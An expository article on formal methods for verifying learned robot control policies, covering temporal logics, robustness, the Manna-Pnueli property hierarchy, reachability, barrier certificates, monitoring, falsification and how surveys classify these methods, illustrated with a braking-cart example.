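# Classifying formal methods for robot learning: abstraction, reachability, certificates, monitoring and falsification

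## What is being verified and how requirements are written

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying exactly how a system should behave and checking, by proof where possible, that it does. They were first developed for digital circuits and software, which have written designs that a proof can follow line by line. Roboticists later applied them to controllers built from planning algorithms and control theory. Many newer robots instead run on a learned policy, a controller that maps observations to actions and gets its behaviour from training. The policy is usually a neural network, which consists of weights and has no written design for a proof to follow. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that such policies are hard to interpret, generalise poorly to situations unlike their training data, and can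 fail under small adversarial changes to their inputs.

Techniques for checking learned policies range from full proof to monitoring the robot while it runs. Each needs a description of the system and a specification (a precise statement of acceptable behaviour).

### The closed loop

A policy on its own is just a function, and few interesting requirements concern the function alone. Whether "brake at 80%" is a good output depends on how fast the robot is moving and on what happens next. The thing to verify is the closed loop: the policy, the robot and its surroundings taken together, each acting on the others over time. In the discrete-time form that Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) use in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, slightly simplified, the loop is

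$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad y_k = h(x_k, e_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(y_k).$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$ (such as positions and speeds), $y_k$ is the sensor reading, $u_k$ is the action, and $\pi$ is the policy. The function $f$ describes the physics and $h$ the sensors. The term $w_k$ is a disturbance, such as a gust or a slipping wheel, and $e_k$ is sensor error. Running the loop from a start state $x_0$ produces a trajectory $x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots$. A slightly wrong action changes the next state, and therefore the next sensor reading and action, so a bound on the network's output at one input is not enough to determine how the robot behaves over a hundred steps.

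The verification question is then whether every trajectory that begins in a given set of starting states $I$ satisfies the specification $\varphi$. Much of the recent literature addresses this question for a "neural feedback system", a discrete-time loop with a neural network as controller. *Closing the Loop* (2026) requires every trajectory of such a system to reach a goal set within a fixed number of steps and to avoid a set of unsafe states at every step. Checking every trajectory is difficult because one simulation covers only one starting state, and $I$ usually contains infinitely many.

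### A cart braking before a wall

A cart rolling toward a wall is about the smallest closed loop for which the question is nontrivial. The state is the distance $d$ to the wall, in metres, and the closing speed $v$, in metres per second. The cart's maximum braking deceleration is 2 m/s². It starts at $d = 3$. The policy coasts until $d = 1.5$, then brakes at 1.6 m/s² until the cart stops. This hand-written policy stands in for a trained network, whose braking would vary slightly from state to state. There is no noise, and the requirement is that $d$ never drops below 0.

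A body that slows at rate $a$ from speed $v$ needs $v^2/2a$ metres to stop, which here is $v^2/3.2$. So for any starting speed above zero the smallest distance the cart reaches is

$$1.5 - \frac{v^2}{3.2}.$$

At 2 m/s the cart stops 0.25 m short of the wall. At 2.2 m/s the formula gives −0.0125 m, because the model lets the cart pass through the wall. A real cart would hit it at 0.2 m/s. The exact boundary between safe and unsafe starting speeds is $\sqrt{4.8}$, about 2.19 m/s. The failure at 2.2 m/s comes from the policy and not from a limit of the brakes, since full braking from the same point would stop the cart in 1.21 m.

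We can answer the verification question for the cart with school algebra. With a real neural network in the control loop, no formula gives the answer, and the rest of the field consists of methods for working without one.

### Transition systems and linear temporal logic

The classical model in formal methods is the transition system. Manganaris and colleagues define it as a set of states, a set of actions, a relation listing which states can follow each state under each action, a set of initial states, a set of atomic propositions (the simplest true-or-false observations about a state), and a labelling function that assigns to each state the propositions true in it. Their example is a robot on a grid map of an office building. A state records the robot's cell and whether the conference room is busy, an action is a move to a neighbouring cell, and a proposition is a fact like "the robot is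 in office 1". A policy picks one action in each state, leaving a set of trajectories. The labelling function turns each trajectory into a sequence of sets of true propositions.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in the late 1970s, is a language for requirements on such sequences. It adds four operators to "and", "or", "not" and "implies":

- $X\,p$ ("next"): $p$ holds at the next step.
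- $F\,p$ ("eventually"): $p$ holds now or at some later step.
- $G\,p$ ("always"): $p$ holds now and at every later step.
- $p\,U\,q$ ("until"): $q$ holds now or at some later step, and $p$ holds at every step before that.

For a robot at a door, $(\neg\textit{enter})\;U\;\textit{open}$ means that the robot stays out until the door opens and that the door eventually opens. If the door never opens, a robot that stays outside still violates the formula. A designer who doesn't want to require that the door opens can use the "weak until" operator $W$ instead.

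The operators nest. The requirement for the office robot is

$$GF\,O_1 \;\wedge\; GF\,O_2 \;\wedge\; G(C_{\textit{busy}} \Rightarrow \neg C) \;\wedge\; F\,B,$$

or in words: visit both offices again and again, stay out of the conference room $C$ whenever it is busy, and go to the break room $B$ at least once. The survey prints the conference-room clause without its brackets. Under the usual precedence rules that version means "if the room is busy for ever, the robot is not in it at the start", a far weaker requirement. Slips like this are easy to make, and a proof against the wrong formula is still a valid proof.

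LTL cannot express every requirement that a finite automaton can. A standard example of one it cannot express is "recalibrate at every second step, whatever happens in between". The larger class of requirements on infinite behaviour that some finite automaton can recognise is called omega-regular.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

LTL cannot specify times in seconds and returns only yes or no, which makes it awkward for machines that move through continuous space. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, uses inequalities $f(x) \geq 0$ on real-valued signals as its atomic statements and adds time intervals to the operators. For the cart, $G_{[0,10]}(d \geq 0)$ means that the cart stays off the wall for ten seconds, and $F_{[0,3]}(v \leq 0.1)$ means that it has nearly stopped at some moment in the first three seconds.

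STL also comes with a number, the robustness $\rho$, for how well a trajectory does. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, define it by recursion on the formula. An inequality $f(x) \geq 0$ gets the value $f(x)$ at the current time. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the minimum of its parts, and "or" the maximum. For the temporal operators,

$$\rho(G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi, t) = \min_{s \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, s), \qquad \rho(F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi, t) = \max_{s \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, s),$$

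which *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements* (2025) spells out for discrete time. A positive value means that the trajectory satisfies the formula and a negative one that it violates it. Exactly zero is a matter of convention, and Donzé and Maler count it as satisfied.

The cart's requirement is "always $d \geq 0$", so its robustness is the smallest $d$ the cart reaches, the same $1.5 - v^2/3.2$ as before. This is 0.25 m at 2 m/s and −0.0125 m at 2.2 m/s. Starting more slowly increases this robustness but can violate the stopping requirement, which has a three-second deadline. From 2 m/s, the cart coasts for 0.75 s, brakes for 1.25 s, and meets the deadline with robustness 0.1. From 0.5 m/s, it takes three seconds just to reach the braking point, so its speed is still 0.5 m/s at the deadline and the robustness is −0.4.

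The number is useful because it bounds how much error there can be without changing the verdict. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) shows that if the robustness is $r$, any other trajectory on which the formula's inequalities change by less than $|r|$ at every instant gets the same verdict. In the paper's opening example, two signals meet a requirement to climb above 10 within two time units of dropping below −10, one by a wide margin and the other barely. A little bounded noise makes the second signal violate the requirement. For the cart, the pass at 2 m/s holds for any position error under 25 cm, while an error of 1.3 cm is enough to turn the failure at 2.2 m/s into a pass.

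This robustness measure does not capture duration or timing. A minimum over time keeps only the worst instant, so a robot that passes close to an obstacle once scores the same as one that stays equally close for an hour. Donzé and Maler draw three signals with identical robustness for "eventually positive", although one is positive for most of the interval and another only just before the deadline. They define a separate time robustness for how far events may shift in time. The two kinds of robustness interact in the cart example, where braking an eighth of a second late at 2 m/s uses up the entire 25 cm margin.

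Fainekos and Pappas caution that the signal $e^{-t}$ violates "eventually at most zero" because it approaches zero without ever reaching it. Similarly, a docking robot that halves its distance to the dock every second never reaches the dock. The practical fix is to write a tolerance into the requirement, such as "within 1 cm of the dock". Control theory treats convergence itself under the notion of stability.

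### Classes of temporal property

Requirements differ in what it takes to confirm or refute them. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) gives the standard way to classify them. It treats a property as a set of infinite sequences of states, and a system has the property if all its sequences belong to the set. A run that ends becomes infinite by repeating its last state. The classification applies a pass-or-fail test to each prefix, or finite beginning, of a sequence, such as whether the robot is at the dock when the prefix ends. The classes differ in how many prefixes must pass.

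| Class | Which prefixes must pass the test | Typical formula | Robot requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | All of them | $G\,p$ | The cart never touches the wall |
| Guarantee | At least one | $F\,p$ | The robot reaches its charging dock at some time |
| Obligation | Boolean combinations of safety and guarantee | $F\,p \wedge G\,q$ | The robot delivers the parcel and never enters the stairwell |
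| Recurrence | Infinitely many | $GF\,p$ | A patrol robot keeps coming back to office 1 |
| Persistence | All but finitely many | $FG\,p$ | A legged robot eventually gets upright and stays upright |
| Reactivity | Boolean combinations of recurrence and persistence | $GF\,p \Rightarrow GF\,q$ | If parts keep arriving for ever, the arm keeps clearing the belt |

The obligation class contains safety and guarantee, and it is exactly the overlap of recurrence and persistence. According to *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, part of the documentation for the temporal logic library Spot, reactivity covers every omega-regular property and so contains all the other classes. *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (Esparza, Rubio and Sickert, 2023) traces the scheme back to 1985 and gives the prefix definitions in modern form. Negation swaps safety with guarantee and recurrence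 with persistence. For example, the negation of "the robot never touches the wall" is "the robot touches the wall at some time", so a search for crashes and a proof of safety both address whether the robot can ever touch the wall.

Safety and liveness properties differ in what a finite recording can show. A recording of a crash shows that a safety requirement has failed, but no recording can show that a patrol robot will never again visit office 1. A liveness property is one that every finite beginning of a run can still go on to satisfy. *Reactive Safety* (2011) notes that a program monitoring a run can therefore catch safety violations but can never conclude from a finite trace that a liveness property has failed. The proofs also differ. Manna and Pnueli prove safety by induction, showing that the condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. Proving liveness requires a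 quantity that measures the distance to the good event and keeps shrinking. Because of such differences, surveys of the field order verification methods by the class of property they support.

Methods that handle only safety properties can clearly handle many requirements. Of 55 specification patterns in a well-known 1998 collection, Spot classifies 37 as safety properties, 12 as recurrence properties and six as other types. The patterns come from software, so the proportions may not carry over to robots. Safety-only methods can also handle goals with deadlines. No finite recording can refute "reach the dock", which is a guarantee property, but a recording can refute "reach the dock within 60 steps" if the robot has not arrived by step 60. A time limit makes a requirement both a safety and a guarantee property, as the fixed horizon in *Closing the Loop* does for its goal requirement.

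A system can satisfy a safety requirement without doing anything useful. Manna and Pnueli describe a specification that forbids two processes from using a shared resource at the same time but omits the requirement that either ever gets to use it. A program that never grants access to either process satisfies this specification. The cart's requirement has the same defect, since a cart that never moves satisfies it.

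### Soundness, completeness and counterexamples

A verification method takes a model of the loop, a set of initial states and a specification, and returns a verdict. The method is sound if it never returns "correct" for a system whose model has a trajectory that violates the specification. It is complete if it returns "correct" for every correct system. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a program that always returns "don't know" is sound and one that always returns "correct" is complete. For systems with continuous states, model checking (exhaustive exploration of a model) is undecidable in most cases, as Fainekos and Pappas note, so no algorithm for those cases can be sound, complete and certain to finish. Most verification tools for learned policies are sound but incomplete.

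They do it by over-approximation, which replaces a set that is hard to compute with a larger one that is easy to compute. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) gives the one-step case. From a set $X$ of current states, the states the loop can reach in one step satisfy

$$R_1(X) = \{\, f(x, \pi(x)) : x \in X \,\} \;\subseteq\; \{\, x' : Cx' \leq b \,\}.$$

The right-hand side is a polytope, a region with flat faces. The user picks the directions of the faces (the matrix $C$), and an algorithm for bounding neural networks computes how far out to place each face (the vector $b$) so that no reachable state lies beyond it. If the polytope does not overlap the unsafe region, every real next state is safe. Repeating the step covers a longer horizon, but the overestimate from each step carries into the next.

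A trajectory that violates the specification is a counterexample. It is spurious if the over-approximation allows it but the modelled system cannot produce it. Suppose a tool cannot compute the cart's braking exactly but can bound it between 1.5 and 1.7 m/s². At 2 m/s, the weakest braking in that range stops the cart in 1.33 m, with 0.17 m to spare, so the proof succeeds. With a cruder bound of 1.2 to 2.0 m/s², the weakest braking needs 1.67 m, and the tool reports a crash. This crash is spurious because the actual policy stops the cart with 0.25 m to spare, so it makes sense to tighten the bound rather than change the policy.

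A sound but incomplete tool therefore needs a third verdict. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) divides the set of starting states into cells and first simulates random starts from each, which finds most failures with little computation. It recomputes each apparent failure in higher-precision arithmetic, to avoid mistaking a rounding error for a crash, before marking the cell as falsified. It treats all other cells as unresolved and runs the computationally intensive sound analysis on those. Searching for violations in this way is called falsification. A confirmed violation proves that the model fails the requirement, but a search that finds none does not prove that the model meets it, however long the search ran.

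### Three forms of guarantee

The meaning of a positive verdict depends on how the model treats uncertainty. Schoellig and colleagues describe two conventions for the disturbance $w_k$, which can either take any value in a bounded set or be random with a stated distribution. When the dynamics are learned from data, the error of the learned model is treated in one of these two ways.

Bounded sets lead to a worst-case guarantee that every trajectory of the model satisfies the specification for any disturbance within its bounds. The guarantee is not probabilistic. An example is that the cart always stays at least 0.25 m from the wall if it starts at 3 m with a speed between 1 and 2 m/s.

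When disturbances are random, one can prove that a trajectory satisfies the specification with probability at least $p$ under the stated noise model. *SENTIL* (2026), a tool for checking such requirements at run time, defines this probability as the share of the trajectory distribution that has positive robustness.

The simulator is often too complicated for anyone to calculate that share analytically, but one can estimate it by running the simulator many times and counting, which is how *SENTIL* obtains its figure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* lists estimating the probability of failure as a separate task from finding a failure or finding the most likely one. The result is a statistical guarantee, which consists of a bound on the robot's failure probability in its simulator and a confidence level. For example, after 299 independent runs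 without a failure, one may state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1%. The confidence level accounts for the possibility of a lucky sample, since a system that failed 1% of the time would get through 299 runs without a failure slightly less than 5% of the time.

The cart example shows how the three differ. Suppose its starting speed is random, uniform between 1 and 2.2 m/s. The worst-case claim is false, because the cart hits the wall at speeds above 2.19 m/s. The probabilistic claim "safe with probability at least 99%" is true, because those speeds make up only 0.76% of the range. A tester who runs 299 trials has about a 10% chance of seeing no crash, and would then correctly report 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If the starting speed is instead uniform between 2 and 2.2 m/s, the failure rate rises to 4.6%, even though the policy and the wall are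 unchanged. The worst-case guarantee for speeds up to 2 m/s still holds, but it now covers almost none of the carts. These figures describe the model, and how far they carry over to a physical cart is a separate question.

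## How surveys classify the methods and the requirements

Surveys can classify a verification method by the specifications it accepts, the model it needs, the size of system it can handle, or the kind of guarantee it gives. Different surveys use different criteria, so the same method can appear under headings that seem largely unrelated.

### Sorting by specification

Manganaris and colleagues treat every method for verifying a learned policy as an attempt to prove that all trajectories from a given starting set satisfy the specification. They sort the methods by the specifications each one supports, because they expect the other features to follow from that. In their view, a method that supports more complex specifications usually scales worse and needs stronger assumptions about the environment and the policy. They base their three ordered categories on Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy of temporal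 properties.

| Category | Specifications supported | Example | Scale, in the survey's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite abstraction | All omega-regular properties | The robot visits both offices again and again | Lowest |
| Reachability analysis | Obligation properties | The robot reaches the dock and never enters the stairwell | Moderate |
| Certificate functions | Invariance and stability | The cart never touches the wall; the legged robot settles upright | Highest |

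Finite abstraction replaces the robot and its surroundings with a finite-state model that a model checker can explore completely. The survey's main example is a 2019 study by Sun and colleagues, who verified a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor with a laser scanner and a neural-network controller. They had to assume linear dynamics and a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which computes a piecewise linear function. Manganaris and colleagues think a faithful finite model is unrealistic in most cases, and add that the number of abstract states tends to explode. They report that the approach has attracted less research than more scalable alternatives.

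Reachability analysis computes which states the loop can reach from given starting states, or from which states it can reach a given region. This suits "reach-avoid" requirements like the one about the dock and the stairwell. Set propagation pushes whole sets of states forward through the network and the physics. Other methods simulate many trajectories and bound how far neighbouring ones can drift apart. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability solves a differential equation that describes a game between the controller and a hostile disturbance. The "moderate" rating averages over large differences between these methods. Set propagation has mostly succeeded on small simulated systems such as simplified cars. The computation needed for classical Hamilton-Jacobi methods grows exponentially with the number of state variables, but variants that approximate the solution with a neural network have handled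 more complex navigation tasks.

A certificate function is a function of the state whose existence proves a property. A Lyapunov function proves convergence by shrinking along every trajectory, and a barrier function proves safety by never changing from its safe sign to its unsafe one. Manganaris and colleagues say that this category scales well and doesn't need an explicit model of the system. The second advantage applies to training a candidate function on recorded trajectories. They also explain that a trained candidate may violate the conditions for a certificate, so some researchers check it with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas has a solution. This check needs the dynamics written as formulas, so the finished proof depends on a model.

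Where stability belongs in the order is debatable. The survey labels it a guarantee property, which puts it in the obligation class. But "get upright and stay upright" has the form $FG\,p$, a persistence property, and not all persistence properties are in that class. One can defend the label because a trajectory that enters a low enough level set of a Lyapunov function can never leave it, and "enter the set at some time, and never leave it once inside" is an obligation property. But this defence uses a fact about the proof method to classify the requirement.

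Some reachability and barrier-function methods also cross the survey's categories by handling STL formulas. Hashemi and colleagues (2023), whom the survey files under set propagation, build a network that takes a starting state and outputs the STL robustness of the resulting trajectory. Ordinary tools for bounding a network's output can then be used to check for negative values, so a reachability method handles many formulas beyond reach-avoid. Other groups have connected STL to Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and to time-varying barrier functions. Manganaris and colleagues acknowledge such overlaps and put each method in the category it fits best.

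The surveys leave monitoring and falsification outside the order. Falsification looks for a single starting state that leads to a bad trajectory, so a partial search can succeed, and it needs few assumptions about the network or the simulator. Monitoring checks one execution as it happens and can halt the policy when something goes wrong. Both scale well and accept rich specifications because they don't try to prove a claim about every trajectory. The order suggests that this combination is impossible, so it can hold only among methods that attempt such a proof, and whether it holds even there has to be measured.

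### Other sorting principles

The older surveys of formal methods in robotics classify work by mathematical language. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) classifies a core set of 63 papers both by formalism and by verification approach. State-transition models were the most common way to describe the robot (33 papers), and temporal logic was the most common way to describe the requirement (27). Model checking was used in 32 papers, and theorem proving and run-time monitoring in three each. The survey mentions machine learning only briefly, as notoriously hard to verify.

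*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025), which Luckcuck and Farrell also worked on, updates the earlier survey and covers 181 papers from 2007 to 2024. Model checking still dominates with 130 papers, followed by run-time verification with 24 and theorem proving with 18. Only 31 papers apply formal methods to a learned component, and the most in any year was six, in 2024. The mix of approaches in those papers is much the same as in the rest, except that generating a controller directly from a specification is more common.

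Azaiez and colleagues warn that their search terms named model checking, run-time verification and theorem proving, which may have inflated the counts for all three, and that their broader search makes the results hard to compare with the 2019 figures. The problem is worse for learned policies, because the search terms omit "reachability", "barrier" and "Lyapunov", and the screening removed papers with no formal-methods term in the title, abstract or keywords. A control theory paper that mentions a "safety certificate" but never "formal verification" would therefore be excluded. The counts describe a research community and its vocabulary, so readers can't use them to judge how common certificate functions are.

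*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* groups methods by the tester's goal. Optimisation, path planning and reinforcement learning are used to find any failure or the most likely one. Importance sampling is used to estimate the probability of failure, by making rare failures more common in simulation and then correcting for this. The survey does not cover formal verification. It counts a system with known internals as a black box if the system is too large to analyse, as a network with millions of known weights can be.

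*Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) starts from the difficulties of verifying policies that a neural network learns by trial and error. A policy runs at every time step, whereas an image classifier runs once per input. Verifying $t$ consecutive decisions of a network with $n$ nodes is roughly like verifying one network with $t \cdot n$ nodes, which raises the worst-case number of cases to check from $2^n$ to $2^{t \cdot n}$. For ten nodes and twenty decisions, this is an increase from about a thousand cases to about $10^{60}$. Randomness in the environment adds a further difficulty.

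Their four groups, which can overlap, are model checking, reachability analysis, verified barrier functions, and simplification, which replaces the network with something easier to verify. A typical simplification trains a small decision tree to imitate the network and then verifies the tree. Simplification changes what is verified but doesn't specify which proof technique to use. Manganaris and colleagues discuss the same kind of work under policy learning, in a separate half of their survey.

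The main table in Schoellig and colleagues has a row for each thing one might learn from data: a model of the dynamics, a controller computed directly from measurements, a policy, or a few tuning parameters. The columns give the prior knowledge required, the treatment of estimation error and the possible guarantee. A Gaussian process, a model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, can support a guarantee that constraints hold with a stated probability. For model-free reinforcement learning, the guarantee is listed as "none intrinsic". The table also shows how guarantees depend on assumptions made during learning. Bayesian linear regression, for example, yields probabilistic guarantees too, but according to the table it becomes overconfident if the designer chose the wrong basis functions.

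*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies methods by the stage of a system's life. Its proposed scheme, for robots that contain large general-purpose models, separates construction, testing and verification, and adds a run-time layer. Verification produces the constraint that a run-time monitor enforces, and testing helps set the threshold at which the monitor intervenes.

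### One barrier function in six schemes

The differences are easiest to see with a single method. Suppose an engineer trains a neural network as a barrier function for a robot's policy, and an SMT solver confirms that the network meets the conditions for one.

| Scheme | Where the barrier function belongs | What it sits beside | What the scheme separates it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manganaris and colleagues | Certificate functions | Lyapunov functions, which prove convergence | Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which also proves safety |
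| Luckcuck and colleagues; Azaiez and colleagues | No heading of its own; theorem proving is the closest | Proofs about hand-written controllers | The same function in use as a run-time monitor |
| *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* | Out of scope as a proof; Lyapunov-like functions appear as guides for a search | Other search guides, such as the closest distance between two vehicles | All uses of such functions as proofs |
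| Landers and Doryab | A group of its own | Simple verified policies that override a network | Reachability analysis |
| Schoellig and colleagues | No row; it appears in the theory of safety and among the guarantees | Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and filters that plan a backup trajectory | The learning method that produced the policy |
| Zheng and colleagues | Verification, then the run-time layer | Contracts between components | Its own enforcement at run time |

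The surveys disagree most about Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Manganaris and colleagues put it in a different category from barrier functions because it supports more kinds of specification. Schoellig and colleagues discuss the two together because both describe a set of states that the robot can be kept inside. Hamilton-Jacobi methods compute the largest such set but require a great deal of computation, while a barrier function usually describes a smaller set and requires less. The robot can then use either one in the same way to check the policy's actions. An engineer whose only requirement is safety could therefore choose either method, which is hard to see when methods are classified by the most general specification each can handle.

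Surveys can also classify the same published work differently. In 2019 Zhu and colleagues took a trained network, synthesised a simple program that imitates it, and proved the program safe with a polynomial barrier function. At run time the network controls the system, and the program takes over when the network's action would take the system outside the proven region. Landers and Doryab classify this work under barrier functions, while Manganaris and colleagues classify it under learning, among policies written as programs. Both classifications are reasonable. The proof covers the program and its region, and it extends to the system under the network's control only because the program can override the network.

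Sorting methods by specification is most useful when someone has a requirement and needs a method that can address it. The requirement has to exist as a formula, though, and for many robots it does not.

### Where specifications come from

Engineers can write the formula by hand, extract it from examples, translate it from ordinary language, or use some other test of failure instead. The requirement that the cart must not hit the wall takes a different form in each case.

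The requirement "the cart must not hit the wall" can be written by hand as $G(d \geq 0)$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall. The formula has an exact meaning, so every method that accepts it checks the same thing. According to Manganaris and colleagues, writing a complete and correct specification gets harder as the system gets harder to model, and robots are continuous, partly random and only partly observable. The cart requirement is easy to write because the model already contains the distance, whereas "fold the towel neatly" has no such number to use.

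Specification mining generates formulas from past behaviour or informal descriptions. Suppose a mining program receives recordings of the cart starting at speeds between 1 and 2 m/s, and finds the largest $c$ such that "always $d \geq c$" holds in all of them. It returns 0.25, the clearance in the run at 2 m/s. A cart that starts at 2.1 m/s stops 12 cm from the wall and breaks this mined rule, although it obeys the real one. If someone adds the run at 2.2 m/s to the recordings without marking it as a failure, the program returns −0.0125, and the rule now permits a collision. Several rules of different strictness always fit the same demonstrations, so demonstrations alone do not determine which rule was intended.

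This search is easy because the template, such as "always $d \geq c$", is chosen in advance. Manganaris and colleagues report that mining from the full STL grammar remains intractable because there are too many candidate formulas and the data rule out few of them. Most techniques learn unconditional formulas from complete recordings, and none can observe an infinite-horizon requirement directly, since recordings end. Researchers have also mined reward machines, which are small automata that define when a task earns a reward. These are easier to read than a reward hidden in a neural network, but most of the experiments used very simple environments, and the most recent ones go no further than two-dimensional navigation, simulated locomotion and driving.

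Large language models have made it more practical to translate natural language into formal specifications. Zheng and colleagues treat a generated specification as only a candidate, and want engineers to check its syntax and types, whether anything can satisfy it, whether it traces back to a stated requirement, and whether it agrees with observed behaviour. One system they describe, TARGET, translates traffic regulations into a small formal language, checks the result against that language, and then builds driving scenarios from it. A related system, SAFE, builds its tests by reconstructing crashes from accident reports.

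Automatic checks catch malformed and contradictory formulas, but a well-formed formula that misstates the requirement can pass. "The cart must stop before the wall" might become $F(v \leq 0.1 \wedge d > 0)$, meaning that at some time the cart is nearly still and short of the wall. This formula is grammatical and satisfiable, and it agrees with every recording of a successful stop. However, a cart that hits the wall, bounces back and comes to rest also satisfies it. The error can be found only by comparing the formula with what the requirement's author meant.

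The remaining option, which may be the only workable one for handling towels, is an implicit criterion. People can label states that show known failures and train a classifier on them, a monitor can flag states unlike those in the training data, or a vision-language model can classify from camera images whether the robot is making progress. Manganaris and colleagues discuss all three as forms of run-time monitoring and report successful use on real one-armed and two-armed manipulation tasks, well beyond the settings in which mined formulas have been tried.

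When a criterion is implicit, the correct verdict is unclear. An unfamiliar state may be harmless, and a vision-language model might well classify the cart touching the wall at 0.2 m/s as a normal stop. One can turn a classifier into a formula by requiring its output to be "no failure" at every step. A proof of that formula would show that the robot avoids everything the classifier labels as failure, including false alarms. It would not show that the robot avoids failures the classifier misses.

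### From formula to automaton to reward

A temporal formula can also shape the policy during training, before the policy is verified. The formula describes a whole trajectory, but reinforcement learning needs a reward at each step, so an automaton is used to turn the formula into stepwise rewards.

The office robot must keep visiting both offices forever, $GF\,O_1 \wedge GF\,O_2$. Manganaris and colleagues give an automaton with three states for this formula. In effect, it stays in one state until the robot visits office 1 and in another until the robot visits office 2, and it enters an accepting state $q_0$ each time the robot has visited both. The robot satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton enters $q_0$ infinitely often. An automaton with this acceptance rule is called a Büchi automaton.

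The robot's location alone is not enough to decide what to do. In the corridor between the offices, the right direction depends on which office the robot visited last. The solution is to let the policy observe the pair $(s, q)$, where $s$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings and $q$ the state of the automaton. When the robot moves to $s'$, the automaton reads the propositions $L(s')$ that are true there and updates:

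$$q' = \delta(q, L(s')), \qquad r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q' \text{ is accepting,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

All such pairs, with these transitions, form the product of the robot's model and the automaton. The automaton state is a small memory that holds only what is needed to evaluate the formula. The reward now depends only on the current pair and the next one, so standard learning algorithms apply.

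Researchers took some years to settle on which automaton to use. In 2014 Sadigh and colleagues used Rabin automata, which accept a run if it visits some states infinitely often and others only finitely often. Hahn and colleagues later showed that for some environments and specifications, no reward derived from the Rabin rule makes the highest-reward policy satisfy the specification. Deterministic Büchi automata have a simpler rule but cannot express requirements such as "the robot eventually stays upright forever". A nondeterministic automaton can express this by guessing when the robot has fallen for the last time, but a learner cannot check that guess because it depends on the future. Manganaris and colleagues describe a solution that restricts the guessing so that the history so far is enough to make each choice.

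Even with a suitable automaton, a high reward does not imply compliance. Learning algorithms usually discount the future, so that a reward $k$ steps away counts for $\gamma^k$ with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Suppose the office robot can choose between two circuits. The long one takes 20 steps and always works. The short one takes 10 steps, but each time there is a 1% chance that the robot gets stuck for ever. With one unit of reward per completed circuit and $\gamma = 0.99$, the two are worth

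$$\frac{\gamma^{20}}{1-\gamma^{20}} \approx 4.5 \quad \text{(long)}, \qquad \frac{0.99\,\gamma^{10}}{1-0.99\,\gamma^{10}} \approx 8.6 \quad \text{(short)}.$$

The best policy by this measure always takes the short circuit. It eventually gets stuck, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0, while always taking the long circuit satisfies it with probability 1. The long circuit scores higher only when $\gamma^{10}$ exceeds 0.99, which means $\gamma$ above about 0.999. If the risk per circuit were 0.1%, $\gamma$ would have to exceed 0.9999. The required $\gamma$ depends on the risk, so there is no way to tell whether a given $\gamma$ is high enough when the risk is unknown.

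This is an instance of a general obstacle. Manganaris and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Yang and colleagues that, for all but the simplest LTL objectives, no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy after any finite number of interactions with the environment. Practical methods optimise a relaxed version of the formula instead. Alur and colleagues proposed a discounted semantics for LTL itself in 2023, which removes the obstacle by changing what the formula requires.

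Other gaps would remain even if the reward were perfect. Training may stop at a mediocre policy, particularly when rewards are rare, as they are for long formulas. The best achievable probability of success may also be below 1. The construction assumes that the robot always knows which propositions are true, so a robot that mistakes the storage room for office 2 is rewarded for reaching the wrong room. A policy may also satisfy the formula without being useful. Manganaris and colleagues mention a robot that must keep returning to its charging station, where the simplest solution is to stay there permanently. They recommend combining such formulas with an ordinary reward for useful work.

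STL requirements do not fit this construction easily, because their time bounds refer to continuous time. Some researchers store the last $n$ states as the memory, which works for formulas with a fixed, finite horizon. Others run a whole episode and use the trajectory's robustness as the reward. A policy trained this way on the cart might learn to keep a large clearance at the starting speeds used in training, but the training score would guarantee nothing about the speeds in between.

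The product of the robot model and the automaton can be used for both training and proof. A learning algorithm samples some paths through the product and adjusts the policy to collect more reward along them. Model checking keeps the policy fixed and examines every path, which is possible if the robot model has finitely many states.

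## Proof on a finite model of the robot

A finite abstraction is a model made by dividing the continuous states of the closed loop into finitely many cells and treating each cell as a single state. The model must over-approximate the loop so that a proof about the model also applies to the loop.

### Building the model

1. Divide the state space into cells, usually with a grid, so that every state belongs to one.
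2. Draw a transition from cell $s$ to cell $s'$ if at least one state in $s$ moves into $s'$ in one step. If this is too hard to decide, draw the transition anyway.
3. Label the cells. A cell counts as unsafe if any part of it is unsafe, but it counts as part of the goal only if all of it lies inside the goal.
4. Model-check the resulting graph.

For a safety requirement, the last step is a backward search. The checker marks the unsafe cells. It then marks every cell with a transition into a marked cell, and repeats this step until there are no more cells to mark. Every start in an unmarked cell is safe. For a general LTL formula, the checker combines the graph with an automaton for the formula's negation and looks for a path that the automaton accepts. If no such path exists, the formula holds.

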